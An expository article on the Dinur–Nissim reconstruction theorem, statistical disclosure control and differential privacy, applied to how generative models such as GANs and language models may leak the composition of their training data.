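# Dinur–Nissim reconstruction and the leakage of dataset composition from generative models

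## Published statistics, generative models and dataset composition

A generative model is a program that learns from a collection of examples and then produces new ones of the same kind. Suppose a company trains one on 10,000 photographs of faces and puts it online. Anyone can generate as many new faces as they like, but the company keeps the photographs private. An outsider wants to know what share of the people in the photographs were men.

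Researchers asked similar questions about published statistics long before they asked them about generative models. In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that a database which answers too many counting queries too accurately reveals almost every record in it. A counting query asks how many records satisfy some condition. A face generator answers counting queries in a loose sense, since the outsider can count the men among the faces it produces. Dinur and Nissim's reasoning may therefore also apply to what a company reveals when it releases a model.

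### Statistical disclosure control

Census bureaus and health services publish statistics about people to whom they have promised confidentiality. They use methods known as statistical disclosure control to avoid revealing individual records. An agency may withhold table cells that rest on one or two people, report every age above some limit as that limit, add random amounts to its figures, or swap details between the records of different households. The risk is clearest in small groups. If an agency reports that two people live on a block and that their average age is 35, each can work out the other's age from their own.

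Statistical agencies have known about risks like this for decades, but they continued to treat tables as safer than individual records. Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023), in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, trace this practice back half a century to the assumption that aggregating data makes it inherently less revealing. The US Census Bureau followed that assumption in 2010. It released individual records for only a 10 percent sample and named no area with fewer than 100,000 inhabitants, but it published tables down to the level of single census blocks, which can have one resident, with no protection beyond swapping some household records.

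The assumption fails because tables about the same people constrain one another. If three men on a block have a median age of 30 and a mean age of 44, their ages sum to 132, so the ages of the youngest and oldest sum to 102. That leaves about thirty possible combinations out of more than 300,000, and each further table about the block can rule out more. Abowd and colleagues ran this procedure on 34 of the 180 sets of tables from the 2010 census. Using published figures alone, they could verify that they had recovered every record exactly in 70% of blocks, home to 97 million people. The records contained block, sex, age group, race and ethnicity, and they matched the Census Bureau's file after swapping, which differs slightly from the original answers. Some specialists in disclosure control still dispute how much such attacks achieve.

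### Generative adversarial networks and access to them

The generative adversarial network (GAN) was the first kind of generative model on which researchers tried to answer the outsider's question. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced it in *Generative Adversarial Nets* as a contest between two neural networks. The generator turns a list of random numbers, called the latent code, into an image. The discriminator estimates the probability that an image came from the training data rather than from the generator. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police.

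Training alternates between the two. The training program shows the discriminator a batch of real images and a batch of generated ones and adjusts it to tell them apart better. Then it adjusts the generator so that the discriminator makes more mistakes. Written as a formula, with G for the generator, D for the discriminator, x for a real image and z for a latent code, the contest is

min over G, max over D of: E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

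where E[·] stands for an average, over real images in one term and over latent codes in the other. The discriminator's adjustments push the sum up and the generator's push it down. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that if the networks have enough capacity, and the discriminator reaches its best response at every round, the generator's output converges to the distribution of the data. The discriminator can then do no better than answer one half for every image. Such a generator, fed on data with 30% men, would produce 30% men. Real networks come with no guarantee of this kind. One failure that the same paper describes is a generator that sends too many different latent codes to the same image, and a generator with that fault could easily get the share of men wrong.

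After training, the company normally discards the discriminator and offers the generator. An outsider's options then depend on their access to the model. With black-box access, they can obtain its outputs but cannot see its parameters, the numbers that training adjusted. With white-box access, they have the parameters too. *Property Inference Attacks Against GANs* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2021), the first study of its kind, divides black-box access into two settings. In the "full" setting, the outsider receives random samples and has no control over them. In the "partial" setting, the outsider chooses the latent codes and also knows the model's architecture and training algorithm. For language models, *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* (Huang, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) lets a black-box attacker write any prompt. It adds a grey-box setting, where the attacker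 also knows the training procedure and the size of the training set and holds similar data. Such an attacker can train shadow models on data of known composition to learn how composition affects outputs.

A property inference attack, also called distribution inference, tries to estimate the make-up of a training set from a trained model. The simplest version needs only black-box access. The attacker draws m samples from the model, runs each through their own property classifier (for example, one that labels a face as male or not), and uses the share of positive labels as the estimate. *QuanText* (2026) notes in its overview of the field that this method assumes the model's output mirrors its private training data.

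### Composition and population share

Composition is the share of records in a training set that have a given property. If the set has n records and P(xᵢ) equals 1 when record i has the property and 0 when it lacks it, then

composition = (1/n) · Σ P(xᵢ)

and 3,000 men among the company's 10,000 photographs make it 30%. The population share is the same share in the wider population from which the owner drew the training set. Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings (2021), in *Attribute Privacy*, illustrate the difference with a hospital. Everyone may know how common a disease is in the country, while the hospital still wishes to hide what fraction of its own patients have it.

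If the company photographed passers-by at random, the dataset's composition differs from the population share only by chance. For a population share p and n photographs, this sampling error is typically about √(p(1−p)/n). With p near one half, it is 5 percentage points for 100 photographs, half a point for 10,000 and a twentieth of a point for a million. An estimate accurate to within two points therefore cannot distinguish the composition of a large random sample from the population share. An outsider who knows the city's share of men, and knows that the company sampled at random, already knows the composition of the 10,000 photographs to within about a point before generating any faces. The model leaks more about the composition only if its output allows a more precise estimate than that.

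Much real data is very different from a random sample. A company that collected mostly pictures of actresses may release a generator that reveals the collection's composition but gives an outsider no information about the city. But if the company knows that its collection has too few men and gives them extra weight in training, the output may match the city and hide the collection's composition.

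The research literature does not always distinguish the composition of a training set from the distribution the set was drawn from. In *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks*, Suri and Evans (2021) take the attacker's target to be the distribution, not the particular set. They define the attack as a game. The model's trainer picks one of two distributions at random, say emails of which 80% are negative in tone or emails of which 50% are, draws a training set from it and trains a spam filter. The attacker examines the filter and guesses which distribution the trainer used. The attacker's success is measured by how much more often they guess a given distribution when the trainer used it than when the trainer used the other. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, also defines the attack as learning about the training data distribution, but its example is the fraction of the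 training set with a sensitive attribute, which is a matter of composition. The distinction matters little for a large random sample, but Zhang and colleagues point out that it does matter for small datasets and for datasets that would be unlikely draws from their own source.

### Reasons to hide composition and reasons to reveal it

Most reasons for keeping a dataset's composition secret are commercial. Zhang and colleagues mention an insurer whose automated quotes might leak how many men and how many women it covers, and a company whose target population would reveal its marketing strategy. In Suri and Evans's spam filter example, an outsider who learned near the end of a financial quarter that the tone of a company's emails had turned negative could guess that the business was doing badly. Zhou and colleagues treat composition as intellectual property because a good dataset is expensive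 to collect. Medical data raises a different concern. Huang and colleagues consider a hospital that trains a chatbot on doctor-patient conversations and does not want to reveal the fraction of its patients with HIV. Whether leaking such a figure violates anyone's privacy is disputed. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) argues that it poses no significant privacy risk because the figure concerns no particular person.

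Other people have good reason to want the figure. A face generator trained on very few dark-skinned faces, or a loan model trained on data from very few women, may serve those groups badly, and the owner has little incentive to disclose the imbalance. Zhou and colleagues propose their attack as a fairness audit, and Suri and Evans also list exposing a biased training set among the uses of such attacks.

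California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data, which may include a dataset's source and when it was collected. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that xAI asked a federal appeals court on 18 November 2026 to stop the state from enforcing the law against it, and that the court had published no decision by 28 November. California argues that public transparency is an important governmental interest, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. The summaries need not include the share of men in the data, so an auditor who wants that number may still have to infer it from the model.

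### Four kinds of leak

Composition is only one of the things a model may give away. Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, brought the various attacks into one framework of games like the one above, and NIST gives similar definitions. For a model that a hospital trained on its patients' records, with Anna as one of the patients, they come to this:

| What leaks | What the attacker finds out | Usual name of the attack |
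|---|---|---|
| Composition | The share of the hospital's patients who have HIV | Property inference |
| A hidden attribute | Whether Anna has HIV, given facts the attacker already knows about her | Attribute inference |
| Membership | Whether Anna's record is in the training set | Membership inference |
| A whole record | The contents of Anna's record | Data reconstruction or extraction |

The facts that help to pick Anna out, such as her age and postcode, are known as quasi-identifiers.

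Under some conditions, membership in a dataset or the dataset's composition can reveal a person's attributes. In a study of people with a rare disease, membership alone reveals the diagnosis. An attacker who can test membership can also try Anna's record with each possible diagnosis and see which version the model appears to have been trained on. Composition usually reveals little about Anna, but an attacker who knows the exact number of HIV patients and the status of everyone except her can work out hers by subtraction. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* observes that when a phone trains a model on its owner's health measurements, a property of the dataset is also a property of the owner.

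Dinur and Nissim's theorem concerns reconstruction attacks, which recover many individuals' secret values from released statistics. Each person in their database has one secret bit, a 0 or a 1, and the attacker uses the answers to many counting queries to recover almost all of the bits. By contrast, a single counting query gives the database's composition, the share of 1s, and the database exists to answer such queries. An owner who wants to hide the composition would therefore have to withhold the kind of answer the database was built to provide, because one accurate answer would reveal it.

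### Differential privacy

The discovery of reconstruction attacks led to a formal definition of what a release of statistics should guarantee. Dwork and Smith (2009), in *Differential Privacy for Statistics*, explain why a release cannot guarantee that nobody will learn anything about a person from it. Suppose someone knows that a woman is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. A table of average heights then reveals her height, even if she never took part in the survey. An agency can instead promise that her taking part makes almost no difference to the statistics it releases.

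Differential privacy is that promise made exact. A randomised procedure K, which turns a dataset into a release, is ε-differentially private if

Pr[K(x) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) · Pr[K(x′) ∈ S]

for every set S of possible releases and every pair of datasets x and x′ of which one is the other plus a single row. In words, adding or removing one person's record can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most exp(ε). For a generative model, K is the whole training procedure and the release is the model. A smaller ε is a stronger promise. Dwork and Smith had in mind values such as 0.1, where the factor is about 1.11, or ln 3, where it is 3. Practice has been looser: NIST gives ε = 19.61 for the 2020 US census, and exp(19.61) is about 330 million, although a worst-case bound of this kind can greatly understate the actual protection.

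The definition protects individuals but gives almost no protection to composition. One person changes the answer to a counting query by at most 1, and the standard method for answering a single query adds random noise with a standard deviation of √2/ε, whatever the size of the dataset. At ε = 0.1 that is about 14 records, or 0.14 of a percentage point in a set of 10,000. The company could publish its share of men this way with an error too small for anyone to notice. The guarantee is also too weak to protect large groups. To raise a group's share from 30% to 40%, the company would have to replace 1,000 of its 10,000 photographs. The permitted factor for a change that large is at least exp(1,000ε), a 44-digit number at ε = 0.1.

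### Comparing a database with a model

A table of counts and a face generator can be compared on four points: what the owner releases, how many counting queries the release answers, how large the error is, and what an attacker recovers. In the 2010 census, the release was a set of tables with more than 150 billion statistics, the error came from swapping households, and the attackers recovered millions of individual records.

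The face generator's release is a stream of samples. The number of queries has no obvious limit, because every condition that a classifier can recognise (male, bearded, wearing glasses) is another query on the same m faces. The error is harder to compare. Dinur and Nissim measure it in records, using the perturbation E, the largest gap allowed between a true count and the published answer. Studies of generative models usually report errors in percentage points. One percentage point is 100 records when n is 10,000 and 10,000 records when n is a million.

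Part of the generator's error comes from random sampling. With 1,000 sampled faces and a true share of 30%, chance alone typically moves the estimate by 1.4 percentage points, or about 145 of the company's 10,000 records. The outsider can reduce this error by drawing more faces, but that will not correct a classifier that regularly mistakes long-haired men for women, or a generator that produces a smaller share of men than its training data contained.

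## The Dinur–Nissim database and the noise it requires

Dinur and Nissim (2003), in *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy*, give each of the n people in a database a secret bit dᵢ, which might be 1 if person i has HIV and 0 if not. A query is a subset q of the people, and its true answer is the number of 1s in that subset:

true answer to q = Σ dᵢ, over all i in q

A curator answers each query q on the owner's behalf by publishing a number a(q), which need only lie within E of the true answer. The errors can be random, come from rounding, or be designed to mislead. An attack that assumes only this bound therefore works against every method that distorts answers by at most E. The attacker knows E and who is in each subset, but none of the bits.

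Dinur and Nissim consider the curator to have failed only if the attacker recovers almost all the bits, with the fraction of errors shrinking towards zero as n grows. Later authors call this failure blatant non-privacy. A curator could avoid it and still leak a lot, for example by publishing a tenth of the bits. Noise too small to prevent blatant non-privacy is therefore too small by any reasonable standard.

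### Three people

Suppose three people have the bits 1, 0 and 1, and an attacker can ask only for the sum of two people's bits. The sum is 1 for persons 1 and 2, 1 for persons 2 and 3, and 2 for persons 1 and 3. Since no bit can be more than 1, the last sum shows that persons 1 and 3 both have a 1, so person 2 must have a 0. The attacker now knows every bit without having asked about anyone individually.

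Now let E be 1. The curator can publish 1 as the answer for every pair. Each pair has a sum of 0, 1 or 2 in all eight possible databases, so all eight fit the published answers and the attacker learns nothing. Even if the curator publishes the true sums, an attacker who knows only that each answer is within 1 of the truth can rule out just the two databases in which persons 1 and 3 both have a 0.

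An error of 1 is large among three people. Among 10,000 people it hides almost nothing, provided the attacker can ask enough questions.

### Asking every question

Dinur and Nissim's first attack assumes unlimited computing power. The attacker asks about all 2ⁿ subsets, then searches for any list of n bits whose own counts are within E of every published answer. At least one such list exists, because the true database qualifies. Many other lists may qualify too, but the first one the attacker finds will be wrong about at most 4E people.

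For the proof, let A be the set of people to whom the candidate gives a 1 when their true bit is 0. The attacker has asked about every subset of people, so it has asked about A without needing to know who is in it. The true count for A is 0, and the candidate's count is the size of A. The published answer is within E of both counts, so they differ by at most 2E, and A contains at most 2E people. Let B be the set of people to whom the candidate gives a 0 when their true bit is 1. The true count for B is the size of B, and the candidate's count is 0, so B also contains at most 2E people by the same argument. Every mistake is in A or B, so the candidate makes at most 4E mistakes.

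With 10,000 people and E = 1, the attacker gets at most four people wrong. With E = 500, an error of 5%, the attacker gets at most 2,000 wrong and so at least 80% right. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) uses this case to illustrate the result. Flipping coins would get about half right, so the bound guarantees better than chance when E is below n/8, here 1,250 records.

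The number of steps makes the attack impossible in practice, since 2^10,000 has 3,011 digits. But the attack shows that only noise proportional to the size of the database can stop an attacker with unlimited queries and computing time.

### The linear-programming attack

The second attack needs far fewer queries and a feasible amount of computing, but it also needs more accurate answers. It has four steps.

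1. Draw about n(log n)² random subsets, flipping a fair coin for each person to decide whether they are in. For 10,000 people, with logarithms to base 2, that is about 1.8 million subsets.
2. Ask the curator about each subset and write down the answer a(q).
3. Find numbers x₁, …, xₙ, each between 0 and 1, such that for every query the sum of xᵢ over the people in q is within E of a(q).
4. Round each xᵢ to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer.

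Allowing fractions in the third step makes the attack feasible. No efficient method is known for finding a list of bits that satisfies millions of such conditions. With fractions allowed, the conditions form a linear program, a system of linear inequalities, which known algorithms can solve in time that grows only as a power of n. A solution must exist because the true bits satisfy every condition.

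A candidate that has the wrong value for 2,000 of the 10,000 people shows why the rounded solution is close to the truth. A random subset contains about half of those 2,000. Some of the mistakes raise the candidate's count and others lower it, so they partly cancel, but rarely completely. The gap between the candidate's count and the true count varies across subsets with a standard deviation of ½√2,000, or about 22.

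Suppose E is 5. The published answer is within 5 of the truth, so a candidate can fit it only if its count is within 10 of the truth. With a standard deviation of 22, that happens for at most about one random subset in three. The chance that it happens for all 1.8 million subsets is one in a number with about 800,000 digits. The number of possible databases has only 3,011 digits, so it is almost certain that no list of bits with 2,000 mistakes fits all the answers. The full proof also covers the infinitely many fractional candidates by checking a fine but finite grid of them. There are enough queries to make it very unlikely that any grid candidate far from the truth fits all the answers.

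A candidate that is wrong about w people misses the true count by about ½√w on a typical subset, so the attacker can rule it out if ½√w is large compared with E. Any candidate that remains is therefore wrong about at most a constant times E² people. If E is well below √n, this is a small fraction of n, and the attacker recovers nearly everyone. Once E reaches about √n, E² is about n and the bound no longer usefully limits the number of mistakes.

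### Why √n is the limit

With 10,000 people, √n is 100. Suppose E is 100 and someone makes up a false database by flipping 10,000 coins. It will be wrong about roughly 5,000 people, and the difference between its count and the true count on a random subset will have a standard deviation of about 35. A difference above 200 would be more than five and a half standard deviations, so it probably won't occur even in 1.8 million random subsets. The curator can therefore publish the number halfway between the two counts every time and stay within 100 of both. The attacker then cannot distinguish the true database from the false one.

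Dinur and Nissim also proved that the bound is tight up to logarithmic factors, by describing curators who preserve privacy with errors only slightly larger than √n. If the bits behave like fair coin flips, a curator can do this by answering each query with half the number of people in it, and publishing the true count only if it differs from that half by more than √n·log n. For 10,000 people that margin is about 1,300, but the true count for a subset typically differs from half by at most 50. The curator therefore practically never has to publish the true count, so the attacker could have written down every answer beforehand.

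Such answers protect the bits completely, but they are useless to a medical researcher. Yet the curator's answer for the whole database, 5,000, is typically within 50 records, or half a percentage point, of the truth. The attacker knows the composition that accurately just from knowing how the data were generated.

Dinur and Nissim show that a curator can preserve privacy with less noise, with errors of about √T, if the attacker is limited to time T and therefore to a limited number of queries. If the attacker can make only 100 queries, the scale of the noise falls from 100 records to about 10.

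√n is also the scale of sampling error in a count. In *The Price of Privately Releasing Contingency Tables*, Kasiviswanathan, Rudelson and colleagues give a crude rule of thumb that distortion seriously interferes with analysis once it is no longer small compared with √n. The attack therefore works in exactly the range where a researcher would hardly notice the errors.

### Fewer queries and wilder errors

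*New Efficient Attacks on Statistical Disclosure Control Mechanisms* (Dwork and Yekhanin, 2008) gives a version of the attack that is faster and easier to follow. It uses n fixed subsets instead of random ones. One subset is the whole database, and each of the others contains half the people, arranged in a regular pattern. To recover one person's bit, the attacker adds up the answers for the subsets that include that person, subtracts the answers for the subsets that don't, and multiplies the result by 2/n. The pattern makes everyone else's bits cancel, except that one person is in every subset and needs a small correction. Dinur and Nissim's linear program could take a number of steps proportional to n⁵(log n)⁴ in the worst case, while this calculation takes about n log n.

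The method also gives the simplest explanation of √n. Suppose that the curator adds independent random noise with standard deviation σ to every answer. The attacker's sum contains n of these errors, some added and some subtracted, and together they have a standard deviation of σ√n. Multiplying by 2/n leaves an error in each recovered bit of

2σ/√n

and rounding gives the right bit as long as this error does not push it past ½. With 10,000 people and σ = 10, the typical error is 0.2 and rounding nearly always works. With σ = 100, it is 2 and rounding is little better than guessing.

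A curator who chooses the errors deliberately can disrupt the attack more than random noise of the same size. If every answer is within E, the squared errors over all the recovered values sum to at most 9E². Each wrong bit contributes at least ¼ to that sum, so the attacker gets at most 36E² people wrong. For E = 5 that is 900 people out of 10,000. At E = 12 the bound exceeds half the database, so the guarantee stops being useful well before E reaches 100. The attack may still succeed at larger E against a curator who is not trying to defeat it.

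Dinur and Nissim's linear program also relies on every answer being within E. One wildly wrong answer can leave it with no solution. Dwork, McSherry and Talwar (2007), in *The Price of Privacy and the Limits of LP Decoding*, drop the fixed limit and choose x₁, …, xₙ to minimize the sum of the discrepancies. Their queries are weighted sums of people's bits, with each weight drawn at random from a normal distribution. With a number of queries proportional to n, the attacker recovers almost all the bits even if 23.9% of the answers are arbitrarily wrong, provided the errors in the rest are well below √n.

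The 23.9% threshold comes from the shape of the normal distribution. Among many draws from it, the 23.9% with the largest absolute values make up half of the total absolute value. To pass off a false database as the true one, a curator does best to falsify the answers on which the two differ most. Once the falsified answers account for half the total difference, the false database fits the published answers at least as well as the true one, so the threshold is exact for this method.

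An attacker with unlimited computing time needs only slightly more than half of the answers to be accurate. No attacker can succeed with exactly half. Dwork and Yekhanin describe a curator who answers half the queries from the real database and the other half from a copy with every bit flipped, so an attacker can't even distinguish a database of all 0s from one of all 1s.

The attacker does not need to ask questions one at a time either. Dwork, McSherry and Talwar mention statisticians who would like a "noisy table", released once, from which they could later compute whatever they need. An attacker can also compute answers from such a table, so it cannot be very accurate on too many questions without allowing reconstruction. Dwork and Yekhanin extend this to synthetic data, artificial records that imitate real ones.

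### Queries about attributes

So far the attacker has been able to name any list of people and ask how many of them have a 1. Statistical agencies do not offer this. They publish counts of people with a given age, sex and postcode. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* restates Dinur and Nissim's results to fit. Each record has a part zᵢ that the attacker already knows, made up of quasi-identifiers, and the secret bit dᵢ. A query sets a condition φ on the known part and asks how many people meet it and also have a 1:

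true answer = Σ φ(zᵢ) · dᵢ

where φ(zᵢ) is 1 if person i meets the condition and 0 otherwise. An example is the number of women born before 1970 who have HIV. Such a query names nobody and treats everyone by the same rule. But if no two people share the same known details, the attacker can work out exactly who meets each condition. A sufficiently varied set of conditions then works as well as random subsets.

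Ordinary published tables can be varied enough to allow reconstruction. Kasiviswanathan, Rudelson and colleagues consider a database of n people, each with d yes-or-no attributes, and a curator who publishes every table that combines the sensitive attribute with two others. They prove that if the attributes are random and independent, and d is somewhat larger than √n, an attacker can recover almost the whole sensitive column from tables with errors well below √n. For 10,000 people, d would need to be a little over 100. Real attributes are correlated, so the proof does not apply directly to a real survey.

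Some published statistics that do not look like counts also work as queries. Suppose that a hospital trains a decision tree to predict HIV from facts that the attacker knows, and publishes how many patients the tree gets wrong. The attacker can run the tree on every patient. If the tree predicts 0 for a patient, it is wrong when the bit is 1, so that patient adds dᵢ to the number of errors. If it predicts 1, the patient adds 1 − dᵢ. The published number of errors is therefore

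Σ dᵢ over patients with prediction 0, plus Σ (1 − dᵢ) over patients with prediction 1

which is a weighted sum of the secret bits. Kasiviswanathan, Rudelson and Smith (2012), in *The Power of Linear Reconstruction Attacks*, use this idea for classifiers and a related one for regression. The coefficients of a fitted logistic regression, for example, satisfy an equation that adds up one term per patient, and because each secret is 0 or 1, the equation can be rewritten as a weighted sum of the secrets. One such statistic reveals little. The attack needs the same statistic for many different combinations of attributes.

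A curator can answer some families of queries, such as histograms or the number of people below each of a series of thresholds, with differential privacy and errors far below √n. The √n bound applies to a large set of queries only if they are varied enough to separate most candidates from the truth.

### Noise for individuals and noise for composition

A single query about everyone gives the composition, and an error of E records changes the answer by E/n. With 10,000 people, an error of √n is 100 records, or one percentage point. A curator who adds noise on that scale makes the individual bits much harder to recover but still reveals the composition to within about a percentage point.

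The formula 2σ/√n allows a direct comparison. The table assumes 10,000 people, independent normally distributed noise on every answer, and an attacker who uses Dwork and Yekhanin's n queries. (Their construction needs n to be a power of two, so the last column is approximate.)

| Standard deviation of the noise | Typical error in composition | Bits the attacker gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10 records | 0.1 percentage points | 0.6% |
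| 25 records | 0.25 percentage points | 16% |
| 100 records | 1 percentage point | 40% |
| 1,000 records | 10 percentage points | 49% |

Random guessing would get 50% of the bits wrong. Between the first row and the third, the attack on individuals goes from almost perfect to nearly worthless, while the error in composition stays too small to matter for most purposes. An owner who wanted to hide that 30% of the patients have HIV would have gained almost nothing. The attacker can also use the composition to guess each patient's bit. In a database with 30% 1s, guessing 0 for everyone gets only 30% of the bits wrong, which is a lower error rate than the attack's in the third row.

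Noise of 100 records does not protect individuals either if the curator adds fresh noise to every answer, because the attacker can ask more questions and average out the errors. With 16 times as many queries, the share of wrong bits in the third row drops from 40% to 16%. The curator has to increase the noise as the number of queries grows, or stop answering.

Suppose that the owner wants to hide the composition, so that an attacker confuses 30% with 50%. In a database of 10,000 records, those shares are 3,000 and 5,000 records, a gap of 2,000. An attacker who knows that one of the two is true, and picks the one nearer to the noisy answer, is right 84% of the time if the noise has a standard deviation of 1,000, and 69% of the time if it has a standard deviation of 2,000. The noise therefore has to be of the order of 2,000 records, or 20 times √n. For a database of a million people, √n is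 1,000 records, or a tenth of a percentage point, while the gap between 30% and 50% is 200,000 records, or 200 times √n. The noise that obstructs reconstruction therefore hides the composition less well as the database grows.

Refusing to answer the question about the whole database would not help much. The attacker can ask about any subset, then about everyone outside it, and add the two answers to get a total that is off by at most 2E.

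This is consistent with Dinur and Nissim's bound, which is a minimum for protecting individual entries. They point out that the information an owner wants to protect, which they call a private function of the database, need not be a single entry, and composition is one such function. Their example is a database that the attacker knows to be either all 1s or all 0s. This could describe a clinic whose patients all have the same disease, where the attacker does not know whether that disease is HIV. The number of patients with HIV is then either n or 0. One query distinguishes the two unless the error can reach n/2, which is 5,000 records out of 10,000, and the answer reveals every patient's status as well as the composition. Noise of √n is far too little here even to protect individuals, because the attacker already knows that all the patients have the same status.

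Dinur and Nissim warn against judging privacy by the variance of an attacker's estimate, because an estimate with a very large variance can still reveal a bit exactly. Suppose a curator answers a question about Anna alone by adding a random even number between −1,000 and 1,000 to her bit. The answer has a standard deviation of nearly 600, but it is odd if her bit is 1 and even if it is 0. A database's composition can leak in the same way. If a curator adds a random multiple of 20,000 to the number of HIV patients in a database of 10,000, the published figure could be in the millions, but its remainder after dividing by 20,000 is the exact count. Noise protects a secret only if it makes databases with different values of that secret produce similar answers.

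### Attacks on real systems

Diffix, a commercial system from the startup Aircloak, answered unlimited counting queries with a little noise. It added more noise for each condition in a query, so a query that listed many names got a useless answer. Cohen and Nissim (2018), in *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice*, avoided the extra noise by selecting each random-looking subset with a single arithmetical condition on customers' ID numbers. On a table of Czech bank loans, they asked 3,500 queries about a group of 73 loans and received answers with noise of standard deviation 4. A linear program then correctly determined which of the loans had a particular status, and it made no errors on three larger groups of up to 142 loans. Aircloak banned such arithmetic on identifying columns. *Reconstruction Attacks in Practice* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) reports that a second team then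 used the latitudes of taxi pick-ups and recovered over 95% of the values it targeted. Aircloak restricted the query language again.

The census attack is more disputed. Abowd and colleagues say it was the first time a national statistical agency showed that the reconstruction Dinur and Nissim predicted is feasible at scale. Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, objects that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, each giving people different identities. Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper argued in 2022 that the attack does no better than guessing, and Muralidhar and Josep Domingo-Ferrer continued to dispute it in 2023.

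Abowd and colleagues answer the first objection with the blocks where they could verify every record. The objection still applies to the other blocks, where several reconstructions may fit. They answer the charge of guessing by pointing to people whose race and ethnicity differ from the most common combination on their block. Anyone who guessed the most common combination would get all of these people wrong. In the perfectly reconstructed blocks, the attack inferred the race and ethnicity of 3.4 million such people with 95% accuracy.

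The Census Bureau adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census, but an order has since banned it from using noise to protect privacy, as Wang (2026) reported in June in *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data*. In August, Census officials conceded that the ban would make some data impossible to publish, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *"Data Privacy" Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) warns that figures on race and ethnicity could be among the losses. Dinur and Nissim's result makes such losses likely, because a curator who is not allowed to add noise has to protect people largely by answering fewer questions.

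## An ideal GAN as a source of answers to counting queries

Dinur and Nissim's attacks use nothing except the answers to counting queries, so they would work equally well on answers from a generative model. To put a query to the company's face generator, the outsider chooses a condition f, such as "wears glasses", draws m faces, and scales the share that satisfy f up to the size of the training set:

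a(f) = n · (number of sampled faces that satisfy f) / m

If the company trained on 10,000 photographs and 360 of 1,000 generated faces wear glasses, the answer to the query "How many training photographs show a face with glasses?" is 3,600. Dwork, Smith and colleagues point out in *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data* that a curator can answer queries implicitly by releasing synthetic data that preserves certain statistics of the original. A company that releases a GAN does not promise to preserve any statistics, but GAN training has a similar effect.

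### Discriminators as queries

Suppose a discriminator returns either 1 or 0 for each image. Its average over the training photographs is then the share that satisfy some condition, which is the answer to a counting query. Its average over generated faces is the generator's answer to the same query. The discriminator can distinguish the two groups only if these averages differ, and training adjusts the generator to eliminate the difference.

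The integral probability metric turns this into a distance between two distributions P and Q:

d(P, Q) = max over f in F of |f(P) − f(Q)|

where F is the set of functions that the discriminator can represent and f(P) is the average of f over P. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *On the Discrimination-Generalization Trade-off in GANs*, describe GAN training in general as an attempt to minimise this distance between the training data and the generator's output. The logarithmic formula of the original GAN amounts to a modified version of the same matching.

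If every f in F is a yes-or-no condition, d is the generator's largest error on any query in F, expressed as a proportion. Multiplying d by n gives the perturbation E in Dinur and Nissim's theorem.

*Synthetic Data Generators* (Bousquet, Livni and Moran, 2019) describes an idealised version of GAN training as a game. In each round the generator proposes a distribution. The discriminator replies with a condition from F whose share in that distribution differs from its share in the target by more than some tolerance, and indicates which share is larger. The game ends when no such condition exists. If the target is a set of n = 10,000 photographs and the tolerance is one percentage point, the finished generator answers every counting query in F to within 100 records, or √n.

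F need not contain the attacker's condition, such as "male". Zhang and colleagues prove that the generator's error on a weighted sum of discriminator functions is at most d times the sum of the weights' absolute values. If d is half a percentage point and "male" is a weighted sum of discriminator functions whose weights' absolute values add up to 4, the generator's share of men is within 2 percentage points of the training set's. A condition unlike any of the discriminator functions may need very large weights, and then the bound is useless.

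A larger F forces the generator to match the data on more conditions, but it also makes it easier to succeed by memorising the photographs. The distance does not penalise copying. Bousquet and colleagues note that a program that outputs its own training set comes close to the population on every condition in F, if F is not too rich and the set is large enough.

### The errors in one answer

The difference between the outsider's estimate of the share of men and the true composition has three parts:

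estimate − composition = (generator's share − composition) + sampling error + labelling error

The "generator's share" is the share of men in an unlimited number of generated faces. It can differ from the dataset's composition because no setting of the generator's parameters reproduces the data exactly (approximation error), because training stopped before it found the best setting (optimisation error), or because the generator learned the population's share of men instead of the dataset's. In the last case, the difference is the sampling error of the training set.

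Zhang and colleagues bound the distance between a trained generator and the population by a sum of similar terms:

distance ≤ approximation error + C/√n + optimisation error

C depends on the discriminators and the chosen confidence level, but not on the generator. The bound is loose. For single-neuron discriminators at 95% confidence, C is about 12.6, so with 10,000 photographs the middle term is 0.13, on discriminator outputs that can range from 0 to 1.4. The typical sampling error for a single yes-or-no condition is only 0.005. The formula is more useful for its rate, with four times as much training data halving the middle term.

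The table gives rough sizes for the share of men in a generator trained on 10,000 photographs.

| Source of error | Typical size | Do more draws reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling of the training set | Up to 0.5/√n, or 0.5 percentage points | No |
| Approximation | Unknown; depends on the generator's design | No |
| Optimisation | Unknown; depends on the training run | No |
| Sampling by the attacker | Up to 0.5/√m: 1.6 points for 1,000 faces, 0.16 for 100,000 | Yes |
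| Labelling | 2 points if the classifier is 95% accurate and the true share is 30% | No |

The labelling error in the last row comes from a simple calculation. If the classifier labels a share t of men correctly and wrongly labels a share u of women as men, then a generator that produces a share g of men yields

labelled share = t·g + u·(1 − g)

With t = 0.95, u = 0.05 and g = 0.30, the labelled share is 0.32. An attacker who knows t and u can recover g by computing (0.32 − 0.05)/(0.95 − 0.05) = 0.30. But the attacker will usually have measured t and u on real photographs, and the classifier may make different mistakes on generated ones.

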